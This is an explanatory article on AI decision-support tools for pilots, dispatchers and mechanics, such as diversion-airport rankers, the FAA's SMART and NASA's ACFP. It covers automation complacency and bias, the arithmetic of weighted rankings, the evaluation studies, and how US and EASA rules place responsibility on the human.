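# AI decision support for pilots and ground crews: how it keeps a human in the loop, and whether the human catches its errors

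## What these tools do, and who uses them

Decision support is software that gathers information, warns, or proposes options while a person makes the decision. Airlines have used simple forms of it for decades, in flight-planning systems and cockpit alarms. Newer products use AI to propose where a flight should divert (land at an airport other than the planned destination), which route avoids a storm, which part a mechanic should replace, or how to rebuild a schedule after a disruption.

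In an invented example, an airliner is an hour from its destination when one hydraulic system loses pressure and thunderstorms close the destination airport. The captain has about five minutes to choose another airport, and a tablet in the cockpit ranks three. The first is 25 minutes away, with a long runway and a company maintenance base. The second is closer but has a shorter runway. The third is 50 minutes away in clear weather. The software scored them on distance, runway, weather and cost, using data that is now 40 minutes old. Since then, a disabled aircraft has blocked half of the long runway at the first airport. A message about it has reached the cockpit, but neither pilot has read it.

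The captain can choose any of the three airports, or one the software left out, but that freedom only helps if somebody notices what is wrong with the first one listed.

### Who decides what

The captain has the final say over the safety of the aircraft in flight. The second pilot, called the first officer, shares the flying, cross-checks the captain and should speak up when something looks wrong. On the ground, a dispatcher plans the flight and follows its progress, and under US airline rules shares responsibility for it with the captain. In the invented case, the dispatcher may well already have the blocked runway on a screen, but is probably following many other flights through the same storm.

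An operations controller manages the whole network, deciding which aircraft flies which trip, which flights to cancel and where to find a fresh crew. The controller has reasons to prefer the airport with the maintenance base, but they have little to do with the next half hour. After landing, a certifying mechanic, who is authorized to sign that an aircraft is fit to fly, decides whether the hydraulic repair is good enough. Air traffic controllers keep aircraft apart and issue the clearances the crew needs to go anywhere. Separate traffic planners, who do not talk to aircraft, work hours ahead to try to match the number of flights to the available airspace.

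A single recommendation can pass through several people with different jobs, but they aren't necessarily independent checks. If the captain and the dispatcher are both looking at the same ranked list, built from the same old data, their agreement adds very little assurance that the recommendation is right.

### From displaying data to acting

Software can leave nearly all of the thinking to the person or nearly none of it. *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000), the usual reference on this subject, divides a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree. A collision-avoidance system, for example, detects the other aircraft, assesses the threat and issues an instruction to climb or descend, but on most airliners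 the pilot still flies the manoeuvre.

The model uses a ten-point scale for choosing and carrying out a decision. At level 1 the computer offers no help. At level 2 it offers a complete set of options, at level 3 it narrows them to a few, and at level 4 it suggests one. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto before it acts. From level 7 upward the computer acts first, and the levels differ in whether it then tells anyone. The table applies the model to the invented diversion.

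| Form of support | What the tablet does | Place in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Displaying data | Shows weather and runways for every airport in range | Acquiring information |
| Highlighting | Marks the runways that are short for this aircraft | Acquiring information, with some analysis |
| Warning | Sounds an alert when an airport's forecast drops below limits | Analysing information |
| Ranking options | Lists three airports, best score first | Selecting a decision, level 3 |
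| One recommendation | Names one airport | Selecting a decision, level 4, or 5 if one tap of approval also enters the route |
| Acting unless vetoed | Enters the new route after 30 seconds unless the captain cancels | Selecting and carrying out, level 6 |

A human is in the loop when nothing happens until a person has approved or chosen it. By this definition, level 5 is the highest level with a human in the loop, because at level 6 the system acts unless a person objects. Human oversight is broader and covers a person's duty and ability to understand, check, correct or stop a system. It can exist at level 6 or above, but the person then has to intervene rather than just withhold approval.

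The levels describe the software, not how people use it. A ranked list, which shows several options in order of the software's scores, is level 3 because it leaves the user a choice. But a captain who has five minutes to deal with a hydraulic failure may read only the first option, and for that captain the tool works at level 4.

### How the software works and how it goes wrong

Some ranked lists come from rules that engineers wrote by hand, such as adding points for a longer runway and subtracting points for each extra minute of flying. The same inputs always produce the same order, and an engineer can trace a bad result back to its cause. These systems usually fail because the rules left something out, because the weights suit ordinary days but not the current one, or because somebody entered stale data. The arithmetic in the invented list is correct, but the data is stale.

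Trained models learn their scoring from past examples. One might estimate the chance of a delay from years of flights, or the chance of a pump failing from sensor readings. They can pick up patterns that nobody would have thought to write down. They go wrong when conditions differ from those examples, as with a new engine type or a storm in an unusual place, and the number on the screen can look just as precise as before. A model trained on where crews diverted in the past can also learn their habits, whether or not those choices were wise.

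Language-model assistants, the technology behind chatbots, produce text by predicting a likely continuation. They can summarise a long notice or answer a question in ordinary words. They typically fail by stating something false in fluent prose, or by leaving the one important line out of an otherwise good summary. AIN's *AI in Business Aviation* (2026) reports an example that Matt Liotta, chief business officer of the charter company FlyExclusive, gave to an industry audience in Miami. He said that a person asked to complete the phrase "cleared for runway" would refuse to guess the number, but an AI model would output one. He advised against using AI for anything that needs the same right answer every time, unless it calls a conventional tool and works with the result.

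On the same panel, Jeff Reis of MyFlight Advisor described using a support vector model for go/no-go decisions. This older kind of trained classifier draws a boundary between "yes" and "no" cases. Reis uses plain statistical regression for other jobs because it is predictable. That is a sensible reason, but predictable software can still be consistently wrong, and a simple formula would fail on the blocked runway as easily as a large neural network.

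Many products combine these methods. For example, a hand-written formula may produce a ranking that a language model then explains, so the ranking can be right and the explanation wrong, or the reverse.

### Tools in use and on trial in late 2026

The largest recent deployment is a ground tool called SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories), which the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began using on a limited basis around Washington on September 21, 2026. SMART combines about 200 streams of data, including weather, flight paths, traffic and controller staffing, to predict congestion hours or days ahead. The FAA said that the software does not control aircraft and that FAA staff must review its recommendations (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Launches AI-Supported Air Traffic Tool*). Its developer is Air Space Intelligence, a small startup that Alaska Airlines had already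 turned to for its own operations (Rose, 2026, *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace*).

On November 10 the FAA announced that it was extending SMART to the airspace of all 22 US en route centers, the facilities that handle aircraft between airports. According to *FAA expands SMART air traffic tool to all 22 US en route centers* (Pope, 2026), specialists in Washington review the data and send scheduling recommendations to a national command center in Virginia, which passes them to the facilities concerned. Local managers there decide whether to act, and controllers remain responsible for separating aircraft. This process gives people at least two chances to say no. But on this account the specialists review the data and the people after them receive a recommendation, which is harder to fault if they have not seen what went into it.

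By the FAA's count, 180 flights had taken new routes with SMART's help, and on average each one saved 10 minutes and just under 80 gallons of fuel. These figures do not include how many recommendations staff rejected, or how many they should have rejected. In October, more than two dozen members of Congress had asked the agency to suspend the Washington rollout until it answered questions about safety evaluation, training and oversight, including the details of a planned 90-day evaluation. The expansion came 50 days after the launch, and Ryan (2026) noted in *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* that the announcement left those questions unanswered.

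Airline operations centers are the next market. In April 2026 Jeppesen ForeFlight, a large supplier of charts and flight-planning software, updated the program that dispatchers use. Jeppesen ForeFlight (2026) presented the update as a way to automate more of the planning while keeping stronger control. In October the company showed its first AI agents, programs that carry out several steps of a task by themselves, on a platform named Airflow. One helps crews swap trips, and another helps planners build crew schedules. The third, Augmented Ops Control, evaluates possible responses when an aircraft or a crew drops out of the plan. The company says this system can weigh fatigue, reserve crews, cost and crew connections, and that it gives its reasoning while human operators remain responsible for acting. Ryan (2026), in *Jeppesen ForeFlight Expands AI Into Airline Operations*, reported that the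 company was still seeking its first airlines for a development phase, with a wider rollout expected early in 2027.

The company's sales material is less firm about keeping a human in the loop. In a press release about the platform, Jeppesen ForeFlight offers customers "as much or as little human control over key decisions" as their operations require. The airline chooses its level on the ten-point scale, so an outsider could not tell whether a human is in the loop just from knowing that the airline runs Airflow.

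Smaller operators already depend on tools like these. FlyExclusive has a forecasting tool that flags a late flight and the tight turnaround that follows. Daniel Harris of the charter brokerage Ironbird Partners told the Miami panel that three people now do work that three years ago would probably have needed eight or ten. A smaller staff also leaves fewer people to notice a mistake.

Pilots mostly use AI before the flight. In July 2026 Jeppesen ForeFlight launched ClearNotams, which turns notams (coded notices about closed runways, broken lights and other hazards) into plain language. It keeps the original wording so that pilots can check the translation, according to AIN's *AI Powers New Jeppesen ForeFlight Features* (2026). A separate connector links ChatGPT to the company's flight-planning app. ClearNotams ranks low on the scale because it recommends nothing. It can still do harm at the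 analysis stage, because a pilot who doesn't know a runway is closed has no reason to question a plan that uses it.

Most AI in the cockpit is still experimental. FOR-DEC AI, made by Kairós Aeroespacial, takes crews through a decision routine that many pilots already learn: facts, options, risks, decision, execution, check. It organises the information, compares the options and points out uncertainty. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) quotes the company as saying, "The pilot remains the decision-maker." The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) accepted only the first 50 entries to a competition at its AI conference in Cologne in September 2026, and picked FOR-DEC AI as one of ten finalists. The conference audience voted on the medals, and a place in the final is not a safety approval. The company's undated brochure, *FOR-DEC Operational Decision-Support System*,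 cites validation in the firm's own Airbus A350 simulator but gives no results, and asks investors for money towards certification.

Research institutes are working on assistants that are more directly involved in flying. The German Aerospace Center (DLR, 2025) studied AIR-DA, which helps pilots follow air traffic control instructions, and looked at workload, situational awareness and decision-making. It also asked how much pilots need to know about the AI to trust it sufficiently. The study is part of the EU-funded JARVIS project and covered three phases of flight, according to CORDIS's *Testing a new digital assistant for pilots*. A related project has flown a digital co-pilot in trials. According to DLR's *DARWIN* page, those flights confirmed lower workload and better awareness, and single-pilot operation is a future use. That would remove the first officer, who is best placed to catch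 the error when a captain accepts a bad suggestion.

Maintenance software is older and less visible. Programs such as Boeing's Airplane Health Management, which TAAG Angola Airlines signed up for in 2024 according to Jeppesen, collect data from aircraft so that engineers can deal with faults early. In the table's terms, this is mainly a warning. A false warning leads to an unnecessary inspection or the replacement of a working part. If the software misses a fault, mechanics are no worse off than they were without it, unless they have stopped looking for faults themselves.

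### Overreliance, underreliance and related terms

Overreliance means following the tool's advice when it is wrong, as when a captain flies to the top-ranked airport and finds only half the runway usable. Underreliance means rejecting the advice when it is right, as when a captain passes over a sound first choice for a familiar airport where the weather is getting worse. In a much-cited 1997 paper, Parasuraman and Riley called roughly the same two errors misuse and disuse, and named false alarms as a common cause of disuse.

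Their explanation is that designers often forget how rare the dangerous condition is. Suppose a fault occurs once in 10,000 flights, and a warning catches 99% of real faults but also sounds falsely on 1% of healthy flights. In a million flights, crews would hear 99 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones. It is fairly reasonable for a crew to learn to dismiss this alarm, but one day they will dismiss a real fault.

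Automation complacency means checking a machine less than the situation calls for, usually because it has worked well so far. For example, a dispatcher might open the weather chart behind every suggested route in January and none by June. Liotta described the same pattern among AI users, who double-check at first and then "get a little bit lazy because it's always right". Workload also matters. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) found that complacency appears when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention.

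Automation bias means relying on a machine's output instead of looking for and weighing the evidence oneself. For example, a first officer might read the plain-language NOTAM summary and skip the originals. This bias can lead to two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the machine did not report it. A crew might land and head for a closed taxiway because the summary left out the closure. In a commission error, a person follows wrong advice despite available evidence against it. A mechanic might replace the pump the software named although a pressure reading on the bench points to a valve.

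Complacency and bias are habits that can go on for years without an accident as long as the machine keeps being right. Good results from a tool are therefore weak evidence that anyone is checking it. To find out whether people are checking, researchers have to measure the detection rate, which is the share of the machine's errors that the human noticed and corrected. They also have to count false overrides, where the human rejected a correct recommendation, because someone who rejects every recommendation would have a perfect detection rate.

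## How ranked lists are built and how they are meant to keep the human responsible

Most ranked lists of diversion airports are made by giving each airport points for several factors and adding them up. How much a pilot or dispatcher can learn from the list, or correct in it, depends on which factors the designers chose and how much of the calculation they show.

### NASA's diversion planner, step by step

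One of the best-documented examples is the Autonomous Constrained Flight Planner (ACFP), a research tool that NASA developed in the 2010s. It grew out of an earlier program, the Emergency Landing Planner, which NASA wrote for the pilots of damaged aircraft. Dao, Koltai and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluation of a recommender system for single pilot operations*, describe how the older planner worked. It plotted a route from the aircraft to each suitable runway, avoiding terrain, dangerous weather and restricted airspace, and then estimated four kinds of risk:

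- En route risk came from the distance and time to the airport, the complexity of the path, the weather along it and how well the crew could still control the aircraft.
- Approach risk came from cloud, visibility, the type of instrument approach and the number of people living under the approach path.
- Runway risk came from the runway's length and width, the landing speed and the wind.
- Airport risk came from the emergency services at or near the field.

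The planner used all this to calculate each option's expected loss of life among passengers, crew and people on the ground, and ranked the options by that number. The cockpit screen had little room for reasons, so it gave them as two-letter codes. For instance, "CE" meant that the cloud ceiling was close to the minimum for the approach.

A single risk figure suits an aircraft with jammed controls. It is less useful when a passenger is sick or the destination is closed, because several airports may be safe and the choice then depends on other factors. ACFP therefore scores medical facilities, distance, fuel, time and convenience as well as risk. The user can also set limits, such as a minimum runway length.

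In *A Human-Autonomy Teaming Approach for a Flight-Following Task* (2017), Brandt, Lachter and colleagues show the planner in use at a simulated ground station, where one operator follows up to 30 aircraft. When a flight gets into trouble, the operator picks one of 13 "plays", such as the one for a medical emergency. The play loads a preset weight for each factor, starts the planner and opens a checklist that divides the tasks between the operator and the software. The planner takes in weather reports, the airports' recorded broadcasts, the aircraft's position and condition, terrain and runway data. It rates each airport on each factor, combines the ratings into an overall score and ranks the airports.

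The planner automatically selects the top-ranked airport and draws the route to it on a map, next to a window showing the weather, the runway and short statements of reasoning. The operator can open the same window for other airports, including ones the planner did not recommend. In the fuller version of the display, a table lists every factor and its weight, and shows the ratings in ordinary units such as nautical miles. In one medical emergency, the planner ranked Cheyenne first because a trauma center was three miles from the airport. Denver was closer to the aircraft, but its trauma center was farther from the runway. An operator who cared more about landing quickly could raise the weight on arrival time and run the search again.

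Once the operator and the pilot agree on an airport, the operator sends the route to the cockpit and the pilot asks air traffic control to approve it. The operator, the pilot and the controller can each object, but the factors and weights are on the operator's screen, so the pilot depends on what the operator passes on.

### The arithmetic of a ranking

Brandt and colleagues do not give ACFP's exact formula. The usual one for tools of this kind is a weighted sum:

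score = (weight 1 × subscore 1) + (weight 2 × subscore 2) + … + (weight n × subscore n)

Each subscore measures how well an airport does on one factor, usually from 0 to 1, and the weights set how much each factor matters. *Development and Evaluation of an Automated Path Planning Aid* (Watts, Christmann and colleagues, 2012) describes a prototype built this way. In *Beyond Recommendations* (2024), Zhang, Feger and colleagues used a weighted sum in a diversion tool that they tested on 32 pilots. The tool's subscores drop steeply when an airport misses a requirement and rise only gently when it exceeds one, so a very long runway can't easily make up for a shortage of fuel.

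Suppose the software considers only runway, weather and time, with weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. Airport A scores (0.4 × 0.9) + (0.3 × 0.6) + (0.3 × 0.8), which is 0.78.

| Airport | Runway | Weather | Time | Score with weights 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | Score with weights 0.3, 0.4, 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| C | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.68 | 0.635 |

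Airport A ranks first, but moving a tenth of the weight from runway to weather puts airport B ahead. The two tie when the weight on weather reaches 0.34. Nobody could defend choosing between 0.30 and 0.34, yet that choice decides which airport the captain sees at the top. A list that shows only the order also hides how close the scores were.

Changing the weights helps when the software uses the right facts but weights them wrongly. It can't reveal a factor that the software leaves out. Suppose an airport D has the same three subscores as A but no parking space left because other flights have diverted there. A and D will tie under every set of weights. A user might happen to move D down the list, but A would move down with it, and nothing on the screen would explain what was wrong with D. Zhang and colleagues' tool had this gap because it didn't account for traffic.

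Stale data causes a different problem, which even a sensible change to the weights can make worse. Suppose airport A in the invented diversion has the blocked runway, and its true runway subscore is 0.2 instead of 0.9. Its score should be 0.50, which would put it last. Now suppose the captain, worried about braking after a hydraulic failure, raises the weight on runways to 0.6 and cuts the other two to 0.2 each. On the old data, A's score rises to 0.82, against 0.77 for C and 0.74 for B, so its lead grows.

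Someone also has to choose the weights. ACFP has preset weights for each kind of emergency. Watts and colleagues avoided this choice in their experiment by entering scores from one veteran pilot, who had unlimited time to consider each case.

Another approach is to learn the ranking from pilots' choices, as Quintero Guzman, Suchan and Djartov (2026) did in *Explainable AI for Emergency Landing Decisions*. Their work is part of a pilot advisory system under development at the German Aerospace Center. In a survey, 46 pilots ranked three airports in each of 12 scenarios. The researchers expanded these into 7,140 scenarios, labelled each new one by its resemblance to the originals, and trained three models to predict the preferred airport. The most accurate model, at 86%, used rules with curved boundaries that are hard to put into words. A neural network reached 82%. The model with the most readable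 rules, plain if-then thresholds on each factor, was the least accurate at 78%.

That is a real loss in exchange for readable rules, but the percentages only measure agreement with labels that were all derived from 12 survey questions. A model could score 100% and still reproduce every oversight of the pilots who answered. The survey also gave pilots only seven factors to consider, which did not include traffic or medical care.

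### The features that are supposed to keep a person responsible

Dao and colleagues give the standard argument for showing a short list instead of one "best" answer. The user may know or want things that the algorithm leaves out, and a list lets the user take them into account when choosing. They add that pilots must understand the basis for the options, because pilots remain responsible for the flight. Designers have several other ways to support that responsibility, and each works only if people behave in a certain way.

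| Feature | What it is for | What it assumes about the user |
|---|---|---|
| Several options | Leaves a real choice | Reads past the first option and compares |
| Visible criteria | Shows why an airport ranks where it does | Reads the values and also asks what is missing from them |
| Editable weights | Fits the ranking to the situation | Has the time, and uses the weights to test an answer, not to obtain one |
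| Stated confidence | Shows where the software is unsure | Checks more when confidence is low, and doesn't stop checking when it is high |
| Explicit act of acceptance | Prevents anything from happening by default | Decides first and presses the button afterwards |
| Recorded reason for rejection | Lets others learn from disagreements | Gives the true reason, and doesn't accept bad advice to avoid the paperwork |

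Some of these assumptions look doubtful. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, a few pilots edited the tool's criteria because it had not recommended the airport they favoured. They relaxed or removed requirements they thought unimportant until the tool recommended that airport, then took the result as confirmation. But one pilot could not get the tool to recommend his preferred airport however he changed the criteria, and he reconsidered his choice. So editable criteria can provide a check, at least for pilots who are willing to change their minds.

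How well confidence displays work depends on the software as well as the user, because a model can assign high confidence to a wrong answer. The displays also cover only the factors the software checks. One mock-up coloured each value green or red according to how likely the airport was to meet that requirement. Every value could be green and the airport could still be closed for a reason the table did not include.

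Accepting a suggestion is often a very small act. In the prototype by Watts and colleagues, the pilot selects a route and presses a lit button marked EXEC, which sends the plan to the flight computer. An investigator could tell from the press that the pilot agreed to the route, but not whether the pilot had compared three airports or glanced at one.

An airline would learn much more from recorded reasons for rejection, because they could help it separate good overrides from mistaken ones. Neither Brandt and colleagues nor the developers of HARVIS, a similar European tool, describe recording them. If accepting took one tap and rejecting took a written explanation, a busy person would have an incentive to accept. Asking for a reason in both cases would be fairer but slower.

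One of three pilots interviewed for *Building Trust by Supporting Situation Awareness* (Storath, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) said that a screenshot from a certified tool could help a pilot in front of a judge. If other pilots think this way, a captain in doubt will also find it legally safer to follow the tool than to overrule it. The features in the table are supposed to make the captain responsible for the decision, but the captain could then use the tool to share the blame.

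### What the NASA evaluations found

Dao and colleagues tested the Emergency Landing Planner, shortly before it became ACFP, with 35 airline pilots in a simulation of single-pilot operations with help from the ground. The pilots played the ground operator and filled in a questionnaire after each trial, giving 210 responses to each question.

More than 80% of the pilots looked at another airport or runway before accepting the planner's first choice, though 43% of those looked at only one. On 73% of trials, pilots said they understood why the planner had ranked its first choice highest. Dao and colleagues warn that the pilots may have worked this out from experience rather than from the display. The pilots' comments afterwards also suggest this. One had "no clue why the recommendations were picked", and another wanted to know why the planner had passed over the closest airport.

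In about 60% of trials, pilots agreed that the planner had made the emergency easier to handle. In 43% of trials, they said they could easily have picked an airport without it, but in another 39% they left that question blank.

We can't tell from this study whether the pilots would have caught a bad recommendation. Dao and colleagues report no deliberately wrong advice, and the script required participants to end up with the planner's top choice whatever they thought of it. They interpret the checking they saw in two ways. Pilots who look at only one alternative seem to trust the tool, and pilots who look at any alternative at all seem to trust it within reason. Both interpretations are plausible, and only a trial that included some bad recommendations could show which is right.

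The 2017 study tested ACFP itself, but on a much smaller group of four dispatchers and two pilots. After about three and a half hours of training, each person worked through two 50-minute scenarios, each with roughly six diversions. In one scenario they had the table of factors, the editable weights and the electronic checklist. In the other they had the ranked list and map window, but no table or weights, and used a paper checklist.

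All six preferred the fuller version. They rated it 8.33 for reducing workload and 8.67 for keeping them aware of the situation, where 9 meant a complete preference for it. These ratings are opinions, not measurements of workload or awareness. Trust differed less between the versions. When asked whether they would rely on the planner's recommendation without hesitation, they averaged 5.67 out of 9 with the extra features and 5.17 without, a difference that could easily be chance. For a very hard task with little time, they said they would rely on it, averaging 8.00 with the extra features and 7.33 without, so people seem most willing to rely on the planner when they have the least time to check it.

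Brandt and colleagues report a clear difference on only one post-scenario rating, confidence. With the extra features, participants were surer that the diversions they had chosen were appropriate (7.83 against 6.33). That added confidence is welcome only if their choices also improved. The paper covers only the ratings and leaves behaviour to a companion report. It also doesn't mention any planted errors, so it provides no evidence on whether a visible table of weights helps anyone notice a wrong answer.

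### HARVIS

HARVIS was a European research project on a similar assistant for an airliner with a single pilot. Bejarano, Rodríguez Vázquez and colleagues (2022), in *HARVIS*, describe a tablet that detects certain emergencies, works out routes to nearby airports and ranks them by distance, time, fuel, weather, runway length and facilities. The pilot can change these priorities by touch or by voice. When there is no great hurry, neural networks trained on past flights predict the landing runway and the path to it. In a severe emergency, the assistant uses a conventional search for a flyable path. The ranking uses parameters that the developers set in advance.

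Eight professional pilots tried the assistant in an Airbus A320 simulator on a flight from Malaga to Munich, once with an engine failure and once with a sick passenger. They took an average of 4 minutes 37 seconds to choose an airport with the engine failure and 3 minutes 37 seconds with the sick passenger. Bejarano and colleagues call this quick compared with the normal process, which seems likely, but no group of pilots did the same task without the assistant.

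The pilots didn't automatically accept the top option. The paper reports what six of them chose after the engine failure, and only one took the assistant's first suggestion. Two preferred the second or third because the runways were longer. Two others flew further to airports they knew, with maintenance hangars, and one flew on to a big airport. In the medical case, four of the eight pilots chose a large airport further away, where they expected better help for the passenger.

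This is encouraging evidence that a ranked list can leave pilots free to disagree. However, they disagreed about priorities, and they could see everything they needed to do so. A false or missing fact is harder to spot. The developers list traffic around the airports, closed runways and out-of-order landing systems among the information still to be added to HARVIS, so the prototype could have made the mistake in the invented diversion.

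Seven of the eight said they would use the assistant in real operations, but they complained that it added to their workload by showing too much data. They also missed having someone to argue with, because HARVIS only presented information.

### What pilots say they want

Storath and colleagues showed their three pilots two mock-ups. One ranked airports according to criteria that the pilot had set. The other ran throughout the flight and flagged possible problems, such as a storm on the way or an unreliable helicopter service, but never recommended an airport. The early interviews suggested that pilots preferred these hints to a ranking.

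The fuller study, *Resilience Through Appropriation* (Zhang, Storath and colleagues, 2023), did not support that. It reports on interviews with eight pilots, seven of whom liked the ranking. Five preferred the ranking mock-up overall, partly because the hints screen was more cluttered, and two preferred the hints. Five said they would like a combination. The pilots watched demonstrations and could not operate either version themselves, so these are first impressions.

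The interviewers also asked what the pilots would do if the airport that looked best lay in a no-fly zone that the tool didn't know about. Several didn't like the question. Seven of the eight said they had to be able to rely on the tool and didn't want to wonder during an emergency whether it was right. One said he wouldn't use the tool at all if he had to wonder about that, because it would take more of his attention than making the decision himself.

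It is reasonable to want that from a cockpit instrument, but it causes a problem when the pilot is expected to catch the tool's errors. The same pilots knew about overreliance. Six said they would double-check the tool's output, and five would make up their own minds before looking at it. Zhang and colleagues see a tension here, which they explain by saying that pilots want to fit the tool into their own thinking without having to act as its inspector. Somebody still has to inspect it, and if the pilot won't do so during an emergency, most of that work has to happen earlier, in testing, training and ordinary flights.

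They wanted to hide airports they had ruled out, and to adjust the criteria when there was time but still get an answer without doing so when there wasn't. They cared less about how the algorithm worked than about where its information came from. One asked whether the data was brand-new or half a day old, and another wanted a link from each suggestion to the original source. Showing the data's age or linking to its source would help with a blocked runway. A "40 minutes old" label next to airport A gives the captain a reason to check the latest messages, whereas details about the weights would not.

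### Reasoning backward from an answer

Many researchers object to ranked lists altogether. Without a list, a pilot starts from the situation, decides what matters, and then looks for an airport that fits. With a list, the pilot starts from airport A and looks for anything wrong with it. Zhang and colleagues call this backward reasoning and argue that it makes people less likely to think beyond the limits of the software. The table next to the ranking omits anything the software didn't consider, such as parking space, so a pilot who checks A against the table will never think of it. Watts and colleagues point out that stress can make this worse. A pilot under pressure may look only for information that supports the software's answer, or may distort the rest to fit it.

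The reply is that pilots need to narrow down the options quickly, and that a pilot who runs out of time while reasoning in the proper order is no safer than one who checks a decent suggestion. To gather the facts for a diversion, pilots have to go through weather printouts, charts and radio calls one at a time while flying the aircraft and talking to everyone involved. In the 32-pilot study, 14 pilots said that recommendations and ranking helped them focus quickly on good options. When the HARVIS researchers asked pilots what they would have chosen without the assistant, five of the eight couldn't say because they would have needed more information first.

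Experts in a hurry also don't compare many options. According to interviews by Zhang and colleagues, pilots under severe time pressure mostly take the first available airport and check that it will work. They do this without a ranked list too, but with one, the first airport comes from the software rather than from the pilot's own understanding of the flight, which might include a half-remembered radio message about traffic.

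The disagreement is therefore mostly about timing. A ranking does less harm to a pilot who already has an airport in mind and can use it to check that choice. Pilots are supposed to keep a plan B ready throughout the flight, and the hints mock-up was meant to help them do so before anything went wrong. It would also give them practice with the tool. One pilot estimated that he had diverted four or five times in twelve years, which is too seldom to learn software used only in emergencies.

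Designers can also hold the ranking back until the pilot has named an airport or set the criteria, a form of cognitive forcing. Some of the 32 pilots suggested this themselves, and one compared it to a captain who keeps quiet so that the first officer will give an honest opinion. This takes time, however, and the captain in the invented diversion has only five minutes.

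## What aviation law and AI rules ask of the human

A captain who has five minutes to choose from a ranked list of airports already has legal duties that predate the software. Those duties determine who is responsible for the choice, but not how well that person has to check the software. The rules that regulators are now writing for AI only partly specify this.

### Duties that predate AI

In the United States, the pilot in command is directly responsible for operating the aircraft and is the "final authority" on its operation (14 CFR 91.3). In an emergency that needs immediate action, the pilot may depart from the other flight rules as far as the emergency requires. Section 91.103 requires the pilot to become familiar with "all available information" about a flight before it begins, with no exception for information a planning tool left out.

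Section 121.533 covers domestic airline flights. It makes the captain and the dispatcher jointly responsible for planning, delaying and releasing a flight. Once the flight is in the air, the captain is in command, but the dispatcher must follow its progress, pass on information needed for safety, and cancel or replan the flight if either of them thinks it can't continue safely. In the invented diversion, a dispatcher who has the blocked runway on a screen has a duty to tell the captain, who is responsible for the landing whether or not the dispatcher does so.

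Some rules limit which options a pilot may choose, so overruling a machine isn't automatically responsible. Under section 121.565, the captain of a twin-engined airliner that loses an engine must land at the nearest suitable airport, measured in time. The two HARVIS pilots who took their twin-engined A320 to familiar airports further away would have needed a good reason under this rule to call the nearer ones unsuitable.

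A mechanic must sign for the aircraft's condition. The airworthiness release that US airlines use certifies, among other things, that "no known condition exists that would make the airplane unairworthy". In Europe, authorized staff sign a certificate of release to service (145.A.50), which also requires that no known problem endangers the flight. Both conditions cover only known problems, so if a monitoring program misses a failing pump and the mechanic has no other sign of it, the signature is truthful and nobody has broken a rule. A mechanic who replaces the wrong part despite having a contrary pressure reading at hand is in a much weaker legal position. The law is therefore stricter about commission errors than omission errors, although the aircraft is equally unsafe in both cases.

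European law gives the pilot in command final authority in nearly the same words as the American rule (SERA.2015). The airline commander may likewise depart from rules and procedures in an emergency (CAT.GEN.MPA.105). European law has no exact equivalent of the American dispatcher. The airline itself holds operational control, and staff in its control center act on its behalf.

### EASA's levels of AI

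EASA sorts AI systems by how much authority the human keeps. This scheme, from Issue 2 of its Concept Paper (March 2024), builds on the four-stage model by Parasuraman and colleagues. The last column applies the scheme to the invented diversion.

| Level | What the human still does | What the tablet might do |
|---|---|---|
| 1A, augmentation | Makes every decision, with better information | Predicts the weather at each airport |
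| 1B, assistance | Chooses, with the software's advice | Ranks three airports, or names one |
| 2A, cooperation | Can check every decision and step in on every action | Sets up the aircraft for the approach |
| 2B, collaboration | Shares decisions with the software and can still step in | Acts as a virtual co-pilot that discusses the choice and takes over tasks |
| 3A, safeguarded automation | Responds to alerts and overrides when safety requires it | Diverts the aircraft and alerts a remote operator |
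| 3B, unsupervised automation | Nothing during the flight | Diverts the aircraft with nobody involved |

EASA cites an assistant that proposes the best diversion airport as an example of Level 1B. The level covers assistants that offer a full list of options, a short list, or a single suggestion that the pilot can accept or amend. The older ten-point scale gives each of these its own level.

Tools with an EXEC button are hard to classify as Level 1 or Level 2A. Level 2A includes software that carries out a plan after the human has chosen it, but the paper also allows some automatic action at Level 1. A developer in doubt should assume the higher level. At 2A, EASA still considers the user to have full authority, because the user can monitor everything and intervene. A tablet that enters a new route unless the captain cancels could fit that description, even though the captain never has to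 approve the route.

Under Issue 2, responsibility does not change at Levels 1 and 2. The paper defers the question of who is accountable at Level 3, because the software would hold the authority at that level.

Issue 2 covers only machine learning, so it would exclude a planner like NASA's, which is built on hand-written rules. That limit makes sense if the concern is unpredictable software, but less so if it is whether the captain will catch errors. The captain sees the same three airports on the same screen with either kind of software, and has no more reason to check one list than the other.

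### What EASA proposes on overreliance

Under Issue 2, a developer should ensure that the system "bears no risk of creating overreliance", and EASA considers systems with that potential unacceptable in aviation. Taken literally, this would rule out any reliable tool, because reliability leads to complacency.

The paper then makes the demand easier to meet by drawing the line between acceptable reliance and overreliance at the user's capacity to perform oversight. It says developers should run tests to verify that users have this capacity. But a pilot may be able to check a recommendation and still not do so on a busy night. A test in which alert volunteers show they can find and operate the override would satisfy the paper's wording without showing whether users still check recommendations after six months.

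Several of the other objectives would help with the blocked runway:

- The software should give explanations that let users judge whether its output is appropriate. These can include the sources of its data and the weight of each factor.
- It should state how confident it is, and detect when conditions fall outside those it was built for.
- It should record its inputs, its outputs and its interactions with the user.
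- Developers should assess whether users will lose skills, and plan training to prevent it.

EASA suggests that the detail of an explanation can depend on the user's trust, because people who trust a system may accept less detail. This works against the rest of the guidance, since those people are the most likely to miss the system's errors. There is a case for giving them more information, or at least different information.

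The paper also expects over-reliance to produce new kinds of human error, and errors of commission to become more likely as systems move from Level 1B to 2A and from 2A to 2B. For the collaborative systems at Level 2B, it asks developers to build software that can detect poor human decisions in time-critical situations and raise an alert. It does not set a test for how often the human detects poor decisions by the software.

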